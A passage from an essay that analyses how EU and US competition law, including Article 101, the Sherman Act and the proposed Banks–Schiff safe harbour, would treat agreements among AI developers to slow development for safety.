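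Outsiders may also be able to pay for a commitment. A leader pause lowers the leader's payoff by 0.04. If leading is worth $1 trillion to the leader and it cares only about money, that is a loss of $40 billion. A government could cover the loss by promising the leader about $42 billion, payable only if no catastrophe happens. That is just over $120 per American to cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 5 percent, which most people would probably consider a bargain.

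A promise of this kind would encourage developers to build a lead so that they could be paid to give it up. People in other countries would also benefit without contributing. A government that can pay for a pause can usually order one instead, which costs taxpayers less but leaves the leading developer worse off.

### Europe: a fair share for consumers

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Its third paragraph makes an exception for agreements that meet four conditions:

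1. They improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
2. They give consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. They contain no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
4. They leave competition alive in a substantial part of the market.

The European Commission takes a "fair share" to mean that the benefits to consumers must at least offset the harm to them. This resembles Kaldor's compensation test, except that consumers must actually receive the benefit. The condition applies to consumers as a group, so some may still lose. For example, the typical customer's gain from a slowdown could outweigh the patient's loss.

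In 2013 the Dutch competition authority applied this test to a plan by power companies to close five coal-fired plants from the 1980s, which had about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The closures were part of a national energy agreement among employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. The authority expected the closures to raise electricity prices by about 1 percent, costing consumers about €75 million a year. It valued the reduction in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles at about €30 million a year. Consumers would have been about €45 million a year worse off, so the authority concluded that the plan would probably not qualify for the exception.

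The authority counted no benefit from the plan's lower carbon dioxide emissions. European power plants need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the total number of allowances is fixed. If the Dutch plants closed, companies elsewhere could use the plants' allowances unless somebody cancelled them. At €30 a tonne, a lasting reduction of 1.5 million tonnes a year would have closed the gap of €45 million. Plants of this size emit several times as much, so the result depended heavily on whether the closures would reduce total emissions or only move them elsewhere.

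If some AI developers agree to slow down and others take over their customers and research, part of the risk moves to companies outside the agreement.

The authority's figures also show how a consumer test differs from adding up everyone's gains. Some of the €75 million would have gone to power companies as higher profit. That money is a loss to consumers but not to society as a whole, so a test of total gains would have left it out.

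After the authority's finding, the Dutch government shut the plants by raising the minimum efficiency that the law required of them.

The same test is easy to apply to an AI slowdown, given estimates of the probabilities. Suppose a slowdown costs each customer $200 a year in higher prices and missed improvements. Regulators often value safety measures at around $10 million per life saved. At that rate, the slowdown breaks even if it lowers each customer's yearly risk of death by one in 50,000. Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe would claim a much larger reduction, while sceptics would claim none. The Dutch authority had emissions measurements and standard prices for those emissions, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, and European law requires the companies to prove the benefits they claim.

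Under its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission counts benefits to society at large if the consumers who pay for them substantially overlap with the people who receive them. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. A lower risk of catastrophe would help AI customers along with everybody else, but protection for people who don't use AI would not by itself justify making customers pay more.

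**Car emissions.** In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The technology injects a urea solution called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. Cleaning more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, which requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 engineers from the companies met regularly and agreed on tank sizes, refill ranges and expected consumption. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

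The agreement spared each manufacturer the cost of competing on cleanliness. Buyers lost the chance to choose a cleaner car, and people who had never bought the manufacturers' cars breathed dirtier air. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price-fixing or market-sharing, so it reduced the fines by a fifth.

AI developers could do something similar under the name of a safety standard. If they agree on a minimum set of tests, each can still do more. But if they also agree not to exceed that minimum, or not to advertise doing so, the standard becomes a ceiling and may leave the public less safe than competition would have. The Commission did not object when the carmakers standardised the AdBlue tank's filler neck or discussed the quality of the liquid, because this cooperation didn't limit how clean anyone's cars could be.

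### United States: effects on competition

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that American courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, so the parties can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition.

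Courts using either approach do not ask whether an agreement makes the world safer overall. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design structures that endangered the public. The Court replied that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It reasoned that competition improves safety along with everything else customers care about, and that a general exception for potentially dangerous products would cover so many that it would amount to repealing the law.

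Developers would have a hard time defending a speed limit after this decision, because they would be arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a client who cares about safety can choose a careful engineer, but a customer who chooses a careful AI developer is just as exposed as everyone else to a catastrophe caused by a careless one. Competition for customers therefore gives developers much less reason to prevent catastrophes than to prevent faults their own customers would notice. I think this is a good argument for changing the law, but it may not persuade a court, since badly designed bridges also kill people who never hired the engineer.

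Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output. The Supreme Court did so for college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because sports leagues can't exist unless competitors agree on rules. AI developers can't easily make the same argument, because they already build models without an agreement.

### Agreements on safety, speed, output and price

How an agreement affects outsiders depends mostly on what the developers agree about.

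| Subject | Example | What customers may lose | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Testing each other's models and sharing incident reports | Little, unless the standard keeps rivals out | Rule of reason |
| Research speed | A common cap on training runs | Better models, which arrive later | Disputed, with a serious risk of *per se* illegality |
| Output | A joint delay in releasing finished models | Products that already exist | Probably illegal *per se* |
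| Price | A minimum price for the safest models | Money | Illegal *per se* |

An agreement on price is price-fixing even when its purpose is good. Felstead gives the example of laboratories that promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. In the subscription example, the developers would still be fixing prices even if they spent the whole extra $400 million on safety.

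Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, depending on its wording. A promise to slow down together would look much worse to a court than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But joint research doesn't stop anyone from racing, so lawyers may steer developers towards agreements that are easier to defend and do less to reduce the shared risk.

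The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause work on similar models too. Felstead considers four versions. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, they have no agreement and face little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause, they risk *per se* condemnation. In the third version, each signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tells them all to pause when any model fails. One company's failure still halts its rivals' work, but an independent auditor with objective tests could help them argue for the rule of reason. In the last version, the law requires the pause, and obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

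All four could stop the same research for the same length of time. Customers would wait equally long in each case, and the public would get the same protection if everyone complied. The law treats them differently because legality depends on who made the decision.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A few days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. The talks had lasted several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable. Both men may be right, because the talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, while Amodei also wanted limits on the speed of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that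 by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Congress already had a proposal before it. On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) called a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences. Press reports mostly described it as a bill about sharing information, but the text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers a good deal more. It has two parts:

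- Companies could exchange information or assistance about AI security risks, such as help with building weapons, loss of human control, theft by China and some other countries, and AI that dangerously improves itself.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks. They would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and of the limits they planned.

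The second part would permit most of the speed limits that developers have discussed. Developers would have to notify the government but would not need its approval. The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers and entrants might not learn what they contained.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what it did served another purpose. That could be difficult, because the leader in the two-developer example prefers an equal slowdown to catch-up since the slowdown preserves its lead, and a court might see preserving the lead as a second purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase security risks overall.

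The bill would not require that customers get a fair share of the benefit, or that the limits be no stricter than necessary. A slowdown that reduced the risk slightly and harmed customers a lot could still qualify. The bill says the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization or boycotts, but this restriction applies only to the first part. Developers that agreed to deny a start-up access to their models might claim the exemption under the second part, as a limit on "use". Their main obstacle would be proving their purpose.

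As of early December, the exemption was not law. Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar one for the annual defence bill in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, and a Bloomberg source said in September that the Banks–Schiff text had been added to the bill. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive.

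The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the final text on 1 December. If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

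### The case for an exemption

Uncertainty about antitrust law can stop companies from making legal agreements. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. A company that loses a private antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused, so even a small chance of losing can outweigh a benefit it would share with all its rivals. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint evaluation in 2025 to models already on the market because they feared scrutiny. Such a limit excludes unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous.

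American law protects some joint research from being ruled automatically (*per se*) illegal, but not agreements that restrict output. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement doesn't necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026.

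Supporters can also use the *Professional Engineers* decision in their favor. If courts can't consider whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry, someone else has to, and Congress is the obvious choice. The agreements most likely to be illegal are those that limit the race itself, such as a coordinated pause, which Felstead thinks could be the most useful safety measure available.

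### The case against an exemption

Opponents reply that companies can already cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads it now, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with concerns, according to Mondaq. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. These replies are convincing for tests, incident reports and threat information, but less so for speed limits.

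For speed limits, opponents argue instead that the government should set them. An official who orders a pause can consult customers and start-ups and has to answer to voters, while developers that agree on one in private answer mainly to their shareholders and would choose the limits that suit them. AI Central points out that a company that helps to set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models. Some of these companies also own stakes in each other. Microsoft, which builds its own models, holds about 27 percent of OpenAI and so has less to gain from competing hard against it.

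Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the matter too.

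The charge is plausible for the combination that Ferguson described. If the biggest developers stop competing on speed while a law imposes large fixed costs on everyone, they face less pressure from each other and from newcomers. The evidence on market shares after advertising bans also suggests that a uniform restriction can protect established firms. An exemption alone would give the leading developers little protection, though, because an agreement to limit speed binds only those who sign it. Everyone else would have a chance to catch up, as the foreign developer does in the table.

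Unlike entrants, customers could lose from an exemption even without new regulation, because the exemption would allow the companies they buy from to compete less.

Felstead's 2026 proposal would give outsiders more protection than the Banks–Schiff bill. Under the proposal, Congress would allow developers to restrict output only in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A start-up or a customer group could see what the developers had agreed and challenge it. The Banks–Schiff bill would also require a specific danger, but it sets no time limit and keeps the notices secret.
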